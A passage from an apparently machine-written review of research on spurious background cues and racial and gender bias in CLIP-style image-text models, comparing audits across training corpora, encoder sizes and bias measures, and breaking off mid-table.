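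| DataComp-1B | 80.4% | 64.2% | 16.1 | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| DFN-2B | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 | 90.8% | 80.6% | 10.2 |

The ViT-B/16 models trained on OpenAI's corpus, LAION-400M and LAION-2B scored equally well on the easy photographs, but OpenAI's scored three to four points higher on the hard ones. In the audit's UrbanCars test, by contrast, OpenAI's model came last. The result depends on which objects and scenes the test combines, and no corpus seems to make a model more or less sensitive to context in general.

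The selection of photographs may also have favoured OpenAI's model. Wang's team chose the groups by looking for errors made by a model trained on LAION-400M, so the test should be hardest for models with similar associations. The ViT-B/32 used for the selection had the largest drop, at 30.2 points. The team therefore left out LAION-400M and ViT-B/32 when studying the effects of scale.

Increasing the training data from LAION-400M to LAION-2B reduced the drop by less than two points at both model sizes in the table. DataComp-1B has fewer pairs than LAION-2B, but the ViT-L/14 trained on it had a drop 6.6 points smaller. This is better evidence for the value of filtering than the audit's 25 points, because the models have the same architecture and loss. The drop also shrank with model size, from 20.0 points for the ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B to 10.6 for the ViT-bigG/14 trained on the same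 data, whereas on UrbanCars model size made little consistent difference.

Ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet had smaller drops than CLIP models of similar accuracy. An ImageNet ViT-B/16 and the DFN-2B model of the same size both scored 85.0% on the easy photographs, but on the hard ones the ImageNet model scored 75.0% and the DFN-2B model 70.6%. Wang's team selected photographs that were difficult for a CLIP model, whereas earlier tests mostly used changes that were difficult for ImageNet models. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the finding by Fang's team that CLIP models lose less accuracy than ImageNet models when test pictures change.

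### An argument about the contrastive loss

Wang and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why training on captions doesn't protect a model from spurious cues. They simplify each picture to two numbers, one for the animal and one for the background. The background number agrees with the category with probability p. Both encoders are linear, and a simpler quantity replaces the softmax loss:

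L = 1/(2n(n − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ [(sᵢⱼ − sᵢᵢ) + (sⱼᵢ − sᵢᵢ)] + a penalty on large weights.

n is the number of pairs, and sᵢⱼ is the unscaled product of image vector i and text vector j. Minimising L raises the scores of matches relative to mismatches. If backgrounds usually agree with captions, giving weight to the background helps widen that gap.

Let the animal's signal have strength 1 and variance σ², and the background's have strength μ and variance τ². For a large dataset, the theorem limits accuracy as follows, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

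- when the background conflicts with the category, accuracy is at most Φ((σ² + 2 − 2μp) / D)
- when the background agrees with it, accuracy is at least Φ((σ² + 2μp) / D)

with D = √((1 + σ²)²σ² + (2μp − 1)²τ²).

With σ = 1, τ = 0.5, μ = 2 and p = 0.95, the model gets at least 97% of the agreeing pictures right and at most 37% of the conflicting ones.

The theorem assumes that p is close to 1 and that the background's signal is considerably stronger than the animal's. With σ = 1, μ has to be at least 1.5. Under these conditions, we would expect many kinds of training to favour the background. The result therefore shows that contrastive training can fail in this way, but not that it fails more than other methods. We also can't learn much from it about softmax or sigmoid specifically, because the simplified loss leaves out softmax's competition between captions and, like the sigmoid loss, raises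 the scores of matches and lowers those of mismatches.

To test the idea, Wang's team put objects on coloured backgrounds and trained two of OpenAI's models further on the pictures. Each of nine kinds of object appeared on its own background colour in 80% of the training pictures, and the test pictures broke this link. Further training with CLIP's loss made the models no more robust than ordinary training on category labels. Captions that named the background colour as well as the object didn't help either, so a model may keep relying on a spurious cue even when captions identify it.

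### How much of the drop comes from the background

The hard photographs in CounterAnimal may differ from the easy ones in more than their backgrounds. For example, a vulture in a tree may be partly hidden or seen from an unusual angle. Rubinstein and colleagues tested this by replacing the backgrounds in both groups with grey. For OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the gap between the groups fell from 15.0 points to 8.5, so more than half of it remained. The gap hardly changed for a DataComp ViT-L/14 (about 10 points) and a DFN-5B ViT-H/14 (about 6 points). The team used the correct label to choose which part of each picture to keep, which may have raised accuracy in both groups.

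In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) blocked parts of each picture from contributing to the image vector to find out whether a wrong answer depended more on the animal or on its background. A CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but the background was responsible for only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors. In most of the errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

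The researchers then built their own test, COVAR, by using an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet categories in 20 kinds of scene. The table shows the share of each model's errors on these pictures that were caused by the background.

| Model | Corpus | Accuracy | Errors due to the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's corpus | 56.5% | 17.1% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 59.7% | 16.9% |
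| ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 59.1% | 15.7% |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 62.2% | 15.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's corpus | 52.2% | 15.6% |
| ViT-B/16, SigLIP | WebLI | 57.5% | 16.5% |
| ViT-B/16, SigLIP 2, 384 pixels | WebLI | 64.1% | 19.8% |

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi conclude that curated data reduces reliance on backgrounds, but the ViT-L/14 models trained on different corpora differ by only 1.4 points. SigLIP and OpenAI's CLIP are also close at ViT-B/16, despite their different corpora and losses. Making the object smaller had a much larger effect, roughly doubling the background's share of errors for most models, to 33.9% for OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and 33.6% for SigLIP's.

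## Crime and character labels given to faces

CLIP and OpenCLIP models readily match cropped portraits with words such as "criminal" and "trustworthy", even though these pictures contain little writing or background that could mislead a model. The training corpus affects which faces get these words, as do the labels, photographs and measures that researchers choose. Audits of very similar models have reached opposite conclusions.

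### OpenAI's corpus and LAION on the same test

In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) tested six checkpoints trained with CLIP's softmax loss: OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, and four LAION models of the same two sizes, each trained on either LAION-400M or LAION-2B. They used about 11,000 cropped portraits from FairFace, split almost evenly between men and women and among seven racial groups. They also used PATA, which has 4,934 pictures of people from five ethnic groups in scenes such as offices and laboratories.

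The crime test reuses the 14 demographic, three crime-related and four non-human labels that Agarwal and colleagues gave OpenAI's CLIP. The demographic labels must have been available in the test, because the crime-related and non-human labels together were given to at most 13% of the pictures, although Al Sahili's paper partly describes the test as a direct choice between those two groups.

Two other tests use adjectives from *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024). The communion test covers warmth, with six favourable words, such as "friendly", and six unfavourable ones, such as "threatening". The agency test covers power and status, with six words such as "confident" and six such as "meek".

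Al Sahili and colleagues report two measures. The harm rate is the share of all pictures that get an unfavourable label. The skew compares two groups, A and B. If p_A and p_B are the shares of each group that get the label,

skew = max( |p_A − p_B| / p_B, |p_B − p_A| / p_A ).

The skew between two groups compares the share of each group that gets a label. It equals the larger share divided by the smaller one, minus 1. In the paper's example, a model labels 12% of Black men and 8% of White men "criminal". The skew is 0.50, because Black men get the label 50% more often. The skew for race is the average over every pair of racial groups, with 21 pairs in FairFace and 10 in PATA. The measure does not show which group gets the label more often.

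The table gives the results for crime-related labels.

| Model | Corpus | FairFace: harm rate | Gender skew | Race skew | PATA: harm rate | Gender skew | Race skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's corpus | 8% | 1.19 | 1.81 | 3% | 1.09 | 3.59 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 6% | 0.45 | 1.64 | 8% | 1.86 | 0.69 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 5% | 1.07 | 1.30 | 7% | 1.98 | 1.34 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's corpus | 13% | 0.23 | 5.28 | 5% | 0.20 | 1.54 |
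| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 3% | 2.18 | 2.76 | 8% | 3.10 | 2.18 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 3% | 2.65 | 4.02 | 7% | 1.24 | 4.64 |

On FairFace, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 assigned crime labels to 13% of the portraits, compared with 3% for the LAION-400M model. The LAION-400M model's crime labels were more skewed by gender, while OpenAI's were more skewed by race. On PATA, the LAION-400M model assigned more crime labels than OpenAI's, and its labels were also more skewed by race.

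Differences between the photographs could explain why these results reverse. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* varied one feature at a time in generated faces. Facial expression affected CLIP's social judgements more than age did, and lighting affected them about as much as age. Neither FairFace nor PATA holds these features constant, and PATA's photographs also include scenes. The study also found that CLIP's judgements were most extreme for Black women, a pattern that measuring skew separately for gender and race can miss.

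### Why the skew needs the harm rate beside it

Skew is based on a ratio, so it can differ greatly between models with similar percentage-point gaps between men and women. If the skew covers all three crime labels together and the portraits include equal numbers of men and women, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 gave crime labels to about 14.3% of one gender and 11.7% of the other, while the LAION-400M model gave them to about 4.6% and 1.4%. The gap is about three percentage points for both models, but their skews are 0.23 and 2.18.

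Ratios also become unstable when few images get the label. FairFace has about 1,565 portraits per racial group. If a model labels 47 people (3%) in each of six groups "criminal" but only three in the seventh, the average race skew is 4.2. If it labels three more people in the seventh group, the skew falls to 2.0. If it labels nobody in that group, the formula divides by zero.

Two studies can find different skews even for the same kind of model. Agarwal's team found that OpenAI's ViT-L/14 gave crime labels to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women in FairFace. The overall rate, about 13%, matches Al Sahili's harm rate, but the skew is 0.68, about three times Al Sahili's 0.23. The teams may have used different portraits from FairFace or combined the three crime labels differently.

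Skew can fall while the harm rate rises. Al Sahili's team also tried Bias Prompts, which removes information about gender and race from the text vectors and leaves the image vectors unchanged. With OpenAI's ViT-L/14 on FairFace, it cut the race skew for crime from 5.28 to 0.98, but the harm rate rose from 13% to 30%. With the LAION-400M ViT-L/14, it cut the gender skew from 2.18 to 0.12 but raised the harm rate from 3% to 9%. The demographic labels may have lost the information that made them fit the portraits, so that more portraits matched the crime labels instead.

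These changes came entirely from the text vectors, so differences between the released checkpoints may come partly from how each represents the word "criminal".

### What holds up in the comparison

Al Sahili and colleagues describe their results inconsistently. They write in the abstract that replacing OpenAI's corpus with LAION improves gender fairness and increases racial skew, but in the figures above for ViT-L/14 on FairFace, gender fairness worsens and racial skew falls. In the results section, they describe LAION's models as more gender-biased at both sizes, and as more racially biased only at the larger size. In the caption of the matching chart, they describe OpenAI's models as more racially biased once the encoder or corpus grows.

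Some of the confusion may come from two tables of differences between models. In the gender table, the rows on encoder size for LAION-400M repeat OpenAI's values. In the race table, the rows comparing the corpora at ViT-L/14 repeat the values for ViT-B/32, so LAION's race skew for crime on PATA appears 2.90 lower than OpenAI's at ViT-L/14, but it is 0.64 higher in the main results. The race table also seems to swap the two encoders in the rows on LAION's size. The counts below therefore use only the main results.

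The corpora differ most clearly in gender skew at ViT-L/14. In three tests on each of two sets of pictures, the LAION-400M model had the higher gender skew in five of the six comparisons and was almost level with the other model in the sixth. At ViT-B/32, it had the higher skew in only three of six. Race skew showed no consistent difference. Across both sizes, LAION-400M had the higher race skew in five comparisons and the lower in six, with one tie.

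The effect of a larger encoder also depends on the corpus. On both sets of pictures, moving from ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/14 lowered the gender skew for crime in OpenAI's models and raised it in the LAION-400M models. Among the LAION models, the larger encoder had a higher race skew for crime in all four comparisons.

When LAION grew from 400 million to 2 billion pairs, OpenCLIP's skew rose in 14 of 24 comparisons and fell in 10 in the main results from Al Sahili's team. The harm rate for crime stayed level or fell by one point. The evidence about corpus size is therefore weaker than the team suggests when it writes that every measure of bias got worse.

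The corpora also differ on the adjective tests. On FairFace, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 chose an unfavourable communion word for 55% of the portraits, compared with 20% for the LAION-400M version. For agency, the order was reversed, at 20% for OpenAI's model and 35% for LAION's. But half the words in each list are unfavourable, so random choices would be unfavourable 50% of the time. A single word whose text vector lies close to most portraits could also strongly affect the result. That might explain why the rate of unfavourable communion words rose from 16% with LAION-400M to 42% with LAION-2B for ViT-B/32, but fell from 20% to 17% for ViT-L/14.

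Image resolution might contribute to the differences at ViT-L/14. The team reports resizing images to 336 pixels for that encoder, which is the input size of one of OpenAI's models, but LAION's models take 224.

### When "human being" is the only harmless label

Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, studied corpus size using much more uniform photographs, 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Dataset in which everyone has a neutral expression and wears the same grey T-shirt. The people photographed had consented and chosen their own race and gender categories. The team kept the three crime-related and four non-human labels from OpenAI's test but replaced all 14 demographic labels with one, "human being".

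The table shows how often the models chose "criminal" for Black and Latino men.

| Encoder | Black men, LAION-400M | Black men, LAION-2B | Latino men, LAION-400M | Latino men, LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 99% | 80% | 98% | 51% |
| ViT-B/16 | 89% | 49% | 84% | 38% |
| ViT-L/14 | 12% | 77% | 2% | 71% |

The two smaller encoders chose "criminal" less often when trained on the larger corpus, but the largest encoder chose it far more often. The LAION-2B ViT-L/14 also chose it for 61% of White men and 28% of Asian men. An audit of only one encoder size would have led to a misleading conclusion about the effect of corpus size.

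These percentages are much higher than Al Sahili's. The LAION-2B ViT-L/14 gave one of the three crime labels to only 3% of FairFace portraits when "a photo of a black man" and 13 similar labels were available. People often write captions like those but rarely describe a portrait as "a photo of a human being". The lack of demographic labels here probably explains most of the difference, although the faces also differ. Adding the label "child" to OpenAI's test similarly halved the harmful labels for teenagers.

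The increase at ViT-L/14 also depends on counting "criminal" separately. Much of the rise for men was matched by a fall in "suspicious person", so many of these men already had a crime-related label from the LAION-400M model. Counting the three labels together would show a smaller rise. This may help explain why Al Sahili's combined rate did not increase with the larger corpus.

*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), an earlier study of the same faces, had similar results. The score for "human being" fell from 0.186 with LAION-400M to 0.094 with LAION-2B, and the share of Black women whose top label was "criminal" rose from 21.2% to 41.3%. The score of 0.186 was already low, which means that the model trained on the smaller corpus also favoured the offensive labels, as did a model trained on OpenAI's corpus.

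These changes may have causes other than the larger corpus. According to the checkpoint names, the LAION-2B ViT-L/14 had processed 32 billion examples, about two and a half times as many as the LAION-400M model. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that batch size, tokeniser and the number of passes through the data may have influenced their results. They also warn that different labels, templates or encoders could easily reverse the results. They argue that the results still matter because they come from the standard template and code that an ordinary user would follow.

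Gadre and colleagues repeated OpenAI's crime-label test on their DataComp models, which were trained on images with blurred faces. The models still labelled a significant proportion of people "criminal", and they classified race, gender and age better than chance. Gadre and colleagues suggest that the blurring program missed some faces, or that the models used skin colour or cues outside the face.

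### Impressions that people share

Forced choices depend on every label in the list. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, avoided this by using one pair of opposite descriptions at a time. For the trait "outgoing", for example, they calculated

m = cos(face, "a photo of someone who is outgoing") − cos(face, "a photo of someone who is shy").

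They did this for 1,004 computer-generated faces and 34 attributes, then used Spearman correlations to compare each model's ranking of the faces with ratings from at least 30 people per face. A high correlation for "trustworthy" shows that the model ranks faces much as people do when they judge who looks trustworthy, but it doesn't show that the model can detect honesty.

The study covers 43 models: nine from OpenAI, 29 from the LAION experiments by Cherti's group, and five that other researchers had adapted to faces. To analyze corpus size, Wolfe's team used 27 of the LAION models, one for each combination of three encoder sizes, three corpus sizes and three training lengths. Unlike the comparisons above, this design separates the effect of corpus size from that of training length. Each value in the table is an average over nine models.

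| Impression | LAION-80M | LAION-400M | LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Cute | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Electable | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Smart | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Gay | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Smug | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Trustworthy | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Dominant | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Agreement with people's impressions increased most clearly with dataset size for trustworthiness. On average, models trained on LAION-80M or LAION-400M did not share people's impressions of this trait, while those trained on LAION-2B partly did. Wolfe's team concludes that impressions of traits that can't be seen, such as trustworthiness and sexuality, emerge only with the largest dataset. The averages support this for trustworthiness, but for "smart" and "electable", models trained on LAION-400M already agreed with people about as much as those trained on LAION-2B did,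 and the correlation for sexuality was 0.30 even with LAION-80M. Individual models also varied, and one trained on LAION-400M reached a correlation of 0.35 for trustworthiness, almost the average for LAION-2B.

Most attributes changed little between LAION-400M and LAION-2B, and nine of the 34 differences were statistically significant. LAION-80M makes a cleaner comparison with LAION-2B because it is a subset of that dataset, whereas LAION built LAION-400M separately with a stricter CLIP filter.

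Wolfe and colleagues tested which factors predicted the correlations across all attributes. Agreement among the human raters was by far the strongest predictor, and corpus size was the only other significant one. Encoder size and training length had no detectable effect. Corpora presumably reflect an impression more consistently when more people share it, so a model has a clearer pattern to learn. OpenAI's and LAION's models largely reproduced the same impressions well, with a correlation of 0.82 between the two groups across the 34 attributes. For most attributes, the LAION-2B models came closer to people's ratings than OpenAI's did.

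The models group these impressions somewhat differently from people. People in the study tended to rate cute faces as trustworthy, but in a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B, "trustworthy" was associated with "smart" and "happy" instead.

Wolfe's finding that encoder size had no effect does not necessarily conflict with Birhane's finding that encoder size reversed the effect of a larger corpus, because the two studies measure different things. If one checkpoint scores "criminal" 0.02 higher on every face than another does, it may assign that label to many more people, as in Birhane's test. But it still ranks the faces in the same order and so gets the same correlation in a test like Wolfe's. A larger encoder could therefore change how often the model assigns a label without changing which faces fit the label best.

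### Closest faces and two-label choices

Two more audits compare OpenAI's models with LAION's, and they disagree about race. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* covers 374 words in categories such as occupation, crime and religion. The researchers measured how evenly each word's 100 closest FairFace portraits were divided among groups. Their measure, normalised entropy, is

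H = −(1 / log k) · Σ p_g · log p_g,

where k is the number of groups and p_g is group g's share of the 100 portraits. H is 1 for an even split and 0 if everyone belongs to one group. A set of 90 men and 10 women gives 0.47. This measure stays stable when one group is rare, unlike a ratio.

The OpenCLIP model in this audit was the least biased of four models by race and the most biased by gender. Gender bias was largest for occupations. The researchers measured, in standard deviations, how much closer each word was to one group's faces than to everyone else's. In OpenCLIP, "terrorist" was 1.05 standard deviations closer to Middle Eastern faces, "felon" 0.37 closer to Black faces and "psychopath" 0.32 closer to White faces. "Ambitious" was 0.53 closer to men and "bossy" 0.60 closer to women. More than half of the portraits closest to "homemaker" showed Indian women.

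The OpenCLIP model was also much larger than OpenAI's, and Al Sahili's results suggest that this could matter, since larger LAION encoders often had higher skews. The audit included a ViT-B/16 that other researchers had adjusted to reduce gender bias. It had the least gender bias of the four models but the most racial bias.

Ali, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision*, found that OpenCLIP trained on LAION-400M was more biased than OpenAI's CLIP in both classification and image search. They tested for gender and race bias in both tasks. In the classification tests, the model chose between two labels, such as "criminal" and "innocent person" or "CEO" and "secretary". They measured the difference between groups as |p_A − p_B|, and for race they used the largest difference between any two groups. They plotted the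 comparison but gave no single number for how much more biased OpenCLIP was.

In two-label tests, a difference in percentage points has the advantage of being the same for both labels. If a model labels 4% of one group and 2% of another "criminal", the difference is two points for both "criminal" and "innocent person". Al Sahili's skew would be 1.00 for "criminal" but 0.02 for "innocent person".

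The next table lists which corpus gave the greater disparity in each comparison of OpenAI's models with LAION's. The rows for Al Sahili's study cover crime labels only.

| Audit | LAION corpus | Measure | Greater gender disparity | Greater racial disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Sahili and colleagues, ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | Ratio | OpenAI on FairFace, LAION on PATA | OpenAI on both |
| Al Sahili and colleagues, ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | Ratio | LAION on both | OpenAI on FairFace, LAION on PATA |
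| *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* | LAION-2B | Entropy of the closest 100 faces | LAION | OpenAI |
| Ali and colleagues | LAION-400M | Difference in percentage points | LAION | LAION |

The audits mostly find that LAION's models treat men and women more differently, except for a small encoder on one set of portraits, but their findings on race conflict. Retrieval covers only the closest 100 portraits, roughly one in a thousand, whereas a two-label test labels every portrait. A model could associate "criminal" with one racial group across the whole collection and still retrieve a racially mixed top 100. Ali also measures the largest gap between any two groups, which gives one unusual group more influence than an average over pairs would.

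The cut-off for accepting a label also affects whether stereotypes appear. Agarwal's team labelled photographs of members of the US Congress with every word that scored above a chosen threshold. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) notes that the lower-probability labels included stereotypes such as "nanny" for women and "mobster" for men. A user who sees only the top label would miss these associations, but they could still affect the results of a search engine that accepts weaker matches.

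None of these audits includes SigLIP, which Al Sahili's team lists among the models left untested. Running the released SigLIP models through the same crime-label test would show how often they assign these labels to faces. But they differ from the models already tested in both training data and loss, so the test would not show which of the two caused any difference in results. SigLIP's scoring rule would also allow a test in which a portrait could match none of the labels. That would often be the right answer, but the tests above force a choice among the labels.

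## Tracing stereotypes to captions and changing the data

The face audits compared a handful of released models that differed in more than their training data, so it was hard to separate the effect of the data from the other differences. Other researchers have compared many more models, counted which people appear with which words in the training data, and retrained models on altered data. Retraining gives the best evidence of cause because researchers can change the data and keep the rest of the training the same.

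### Association tests on 131 models

The effect size d described earlier compares how close two groups lie to pleasant items. It comes from an embedding association test modelled on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair a group with pleasant or unpleasant words. This invented example has two flowers and two insects.

| Picture | Average similarity to pleasant words | Average similarity to unpleasant words | Difference |
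|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Tulip | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Beetle | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Wasp | 0.20 | 0.21 | −0.01 |

The differences average 0.03 for the flowers and 0 for the insects. Dividing the gap of 0.03 by the standard deviation of all four differences, 0.021, gives an effect size d of 1.44. If all the differences were ten times smaller, d would still be 1.44, so d measures how cleanly a model separates the groups, not how large the gap is.

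Ghate and colleagues tested five pairs of groups. Their pleasant set, which included pictures of lakes, and their unpleasant set, which included pictures of war, each contained 25 images and 25 words that people had rated in earlier studies. They compared images with images, words with words, and each with the other. They ran 26 tests on each of the 131 models, for a total of 3,406 results. A positive d means that the group listed first below is closer to the pleasant items, which is the direction the team expected from research on people.

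| Groups | Average d | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Instruments and weapons | 1.49 | 0.39 |
| Flowers and insects | 1.34 | 0.45 |
| Women and men | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| European Americans and African Americans | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Young and old people | 0.01 | 0.74 |

The social associations are weaker than the others and vary more. The average for age is close to zero because older people were closer to the pleasant items in image-only tests, while younger people were closer to them in text-only tests.

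### How much the corpus explains

To find out which features of a model predict its associations, Ghate's team fitted a regression of the form

d = baseline + corpus + architecture + β₁ · log(parameters) + β₂ · log(corpus size),

with further adjustments for each type of test. The corpus term gives the difference in d between models trained on a given family of corpora and models trained on CC12M, if the other features are equal. The team chose CC12M for comparison because it expected that corpus to produce the least bias. CC12M's developers had replaced people's names with a generic placeholder.

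| Corpus family | Difference in d from CC12M |
|---|---|
| DFN | 0.608 |
| CommonPool | 0.399 |
| Merged-2B (a mix of public sources) | 0.396 |
| WebLI | 0.387 |
| DataComp | 0.360 |
| OpenAI's corpus | 0.351 |
| LAION | 0.333 |
| MetaCLIP | 0.314 |

All eight differences are statistically significant, while architecture, model size and corpus size had no significant effect. Ghate and colleagues conclude that the corpus is the most important predictor, but they do not report what share of the variation it explains. The standard deviation of all 3,406 results is about 0.77, so most of these corpora differ from CC12M by about half a standard deviation. Apart from DFN, they differ from one another by at most 0.085, or about a tenth of a standard deviation, and OpenAI's corpus and LAION are almost level. The regression therefore shows a much clearer difference between CC12M and the large web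 corpora than among the corpora behind CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP.

The regression also has no term for the loss. The models trained on WebLI generally use the sigmoid loss, so WebLI's coefficient includes any effect of that loss. This coefficient is close to those of the corpora used with the softmax loss, so there is no sign of a large effect, although opposite effects of the loss and the data could cancel out.

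Ghate's team also concludes that corpora filtered to improve performance tend to produce more bias. The coefficient for DFN, whose developers used a neural network to select pairs, supports this. The other coefficients show no clear pattern. DataComp has a lower coefficient than CommonPool, the pool it was selected from, and MetaCLIP, which was balanced, has the lowest of all eight.

Even DFN's result mixes social bias with other associations. Eight of the 26 tests concern flowers, insects, instruments and weapons, and the regression gives each corpus a single coefficient across all 26. Models that performed better on a suite of 35 tasks also tended to have a larger d on these non-human tests, with correlations of 0.44 to 0.82. DFN models are accurate, so part of their high coefficient may reflect a stronger association of flowers with pleasantness. For gender, better models tended to have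 a lower d in two of the four combinations of images and text. They associated men more closely with pleasant items, which lowered d because the team had listed women first. A low coefficient can therefore mean either a weak association or one in the unexpected direction.

### Counting people in LAION-400M

To identify the captions responsible for an association, researchers need to know who appears in the pictures as well as how the corpora differ. LAION-400M did not include that information about people. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* describes an attempt to add it to the 375.7 million image-caption pairs that the researchers could download, about 91% of the original set.

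A detection program first drew a box around each person. The researchers discarded boxes less than 30 pixels wide or high, which left about 200 million people in 107.5 million images. Three language models that accept images then labelled the apparent gender of people in a sample of 3 million boxes. The researchers took 100,000 of these boxes on which the models mostly agreed and used them to train a version of SigLIP, which then labelled every box as female, male, mixed or unclear. A similar classifier assigned each box one of seven racial or ethnic groups, or "unclear".

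Two people checked the labels on 648 images. They found no case where the classifier had confused men with women, although it sometimes inferred gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden. On race, the classifier agreed with the checkers about as well as they agreed with each other (0.638 versus 0.654, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women. The researchers then searched the captions for 63 words related to crime and compared the people in the matching pictures with those in the whole dataset.

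| Group | Change in share when the caption has a crime word |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

The figure for Middle Eastern people means that their share roughly tripled. This fits the finding that "terrorist" lay especially close to Middle Eastern faces in an OpenCLIP model, although that model was trained on LAION-2B. The counts do not show that the captions call these people criminals, since a caption with a crime word could accompany a picture of a victim, a police officer or an actor. But CLIP's training uses only the pairing of picture and text, so a model could learn the same association from all of these pairs.

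Among captions that a sentiment program did not rate as neutral, 33% of those for pictures of men were negative, compared with 21% for pictures of women. Among racial groups, the share was highest for Middle Eastern people, at 40%.

### Predicting a model's gender bias from the counts

The researchers next tested whether such counts predict what a model learns. For each word c that describes a kind of person, such as "sailor", they calculated

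x(c) = W(c) / (W(c) + M(c)),

where W(c) is the number of captions that contain the word and accompany pictures showing only women, and M(c) is the same count for men. They measured the model's bias in standard deviations, as the gap between the word's average similarity to pictures of women and to pictures of men. They then drew the best straight line through the results for 2,261 words, each of which occurred at least 100 times in LAION-400M.

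For a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, the line explained between 57% and 71% of the variation in bias from word to word. The percentage depended on which photographs of men and women the researchers used to test the model, and was highest for photographs from LAION-400M itself. The pattern was similar across 12 CLIP models. The fit was weaker for a second list of 356 words, probably because it included more adjectives that also describe things other than people.

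These percentages are based on squared errors, which can make the predictions seem more precise than they are. A line that explains 64% of the variation still has a typical error 60% as large as the error from predicting the average bias for every word.

The strong relationship is what we would expect if models learn gender associations from captions, but a linear fit cannot prove that they do, and the researchers did not test this by changing captions and retraining the model. Web pages in general may show more men than women with the word "sailor", so LAION's counts might also predict the bias of a model trained on different web data. The results for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, suggest that this can happen with closely related data. Its developers trained it on subsets of LAION-5B, and the counts from LAION-400M explained 63% to 64% of the variation in how often it generated images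 of women. A useful control would test whether each corpus predicts the bias of its own models better than the bias of models trained on other data.

The fit also doesn't show whether models exaggerate the bias in their data. The counts are proportions and the model's bias is measured in standard deviations, so the two have no common scale. The unexplained part doesn't have to come from the model, since some of it may come from wrong labels and some from indirect links between words. If "toolbox" often appears in captions with "mechanic", and "mechanic" mostly accompanies pictures of men, a model might connect toolboxes with men even if few pictures of toolboxes show anyone. Using curves instead of straight lines improved the predictions by only one to three points.

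The researchers could not reach a conclusion about race because too few of the words occurred often enough with people who were not White, so the evidence that direct counts predict a model's bias covers only gender.

### Balancing gender and occupation in WebLI

Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP THE BIAS*, changed the data and retrained the models. Their method gives each image-text pair a weight q between 0 and 1, which determines its chance of staying in the corpus. In simplified form, let s be 1 if a pair shows or mentions a woman and 0 if it shows or mentions a man, and let y be 1 if it involves a given occupation. The method chooses weights that keep two averages close to zero:

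average of q · (s − ½) and average of q · (s − ½) · y.

Keeping the first average close to zero makes men and women about equally common overall, and keeping the second close to zero does the same within the occupation. Suppose 100 pairs involve nurses, 80 with women and 20 with men. Giving the women's pairs a weight of 0.25 and the men's a weight of 1 leaves about 20 of each. The second average is then zero, because 20 pairs contribute +½ each and 20 contribute −½ each. This example removes 60 of the 100 pairs, but the actual procedure removed only about 10% of the corpus.

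The team also made a version that balanced gender against related concepts, such as "computer" and "briefcase". They reasoned that even if the data contained equal numbers of male and female pilots, a model could still associate pilots with men because cockpits resemble other machines.

The team trained more than 150 models, most of them CLIP models that each processed a billion examples from WebLI. One test measured whether models matched 8,000 ImageNet pictures more closely with the label "man" or "woman", though the pictures mostly give no reason to choose either. Balancing the data reduced the bias toward one gender, and adding the related concepts often reduced it further. Using balanced data for only the last 10% of training also had a large effect.

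Balancing also reduced associations between gender and occupation, but here the reduction depended on how much of the training used balanced data, regardless of whether that data came first or last. Including the related concepts made the reduction smaller, probably because the method could not satisfy so many conditions at once. The models still recognised men and women about as well as before, so the associations had not weakened simply because the models could no longer recognise gender.

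Balancing the data improved these CLIP models' average classification accuracy but made them worse at retrieval. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues traced this to the removal of image-text pairs that show people, who appear in few ImageNet pictures but in more than 40% of those in the COCO retrieval test. A change meant to affect one stereotype can therefore affect performance on unrelated subjects by changing how often those subjects appear in the data.

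### The same change in a SigLIP model

The team then trained two SigLIP models with ViT-B/16 image encoders on 10 billion examples each, one with balancing and one without. Both used a version of WebLI that excluded pairs with low image-text similarity. To measure bias, the team gave each model a picture of a man and a picture of a woman and recorded which one it matched more closely to an occupation. The first three rows give the difference, in percentage points, between how often the model chose the man and how often it chose the woman, for the occupation where that difference was largest. The other rows give accuracy in percent.

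| Test | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
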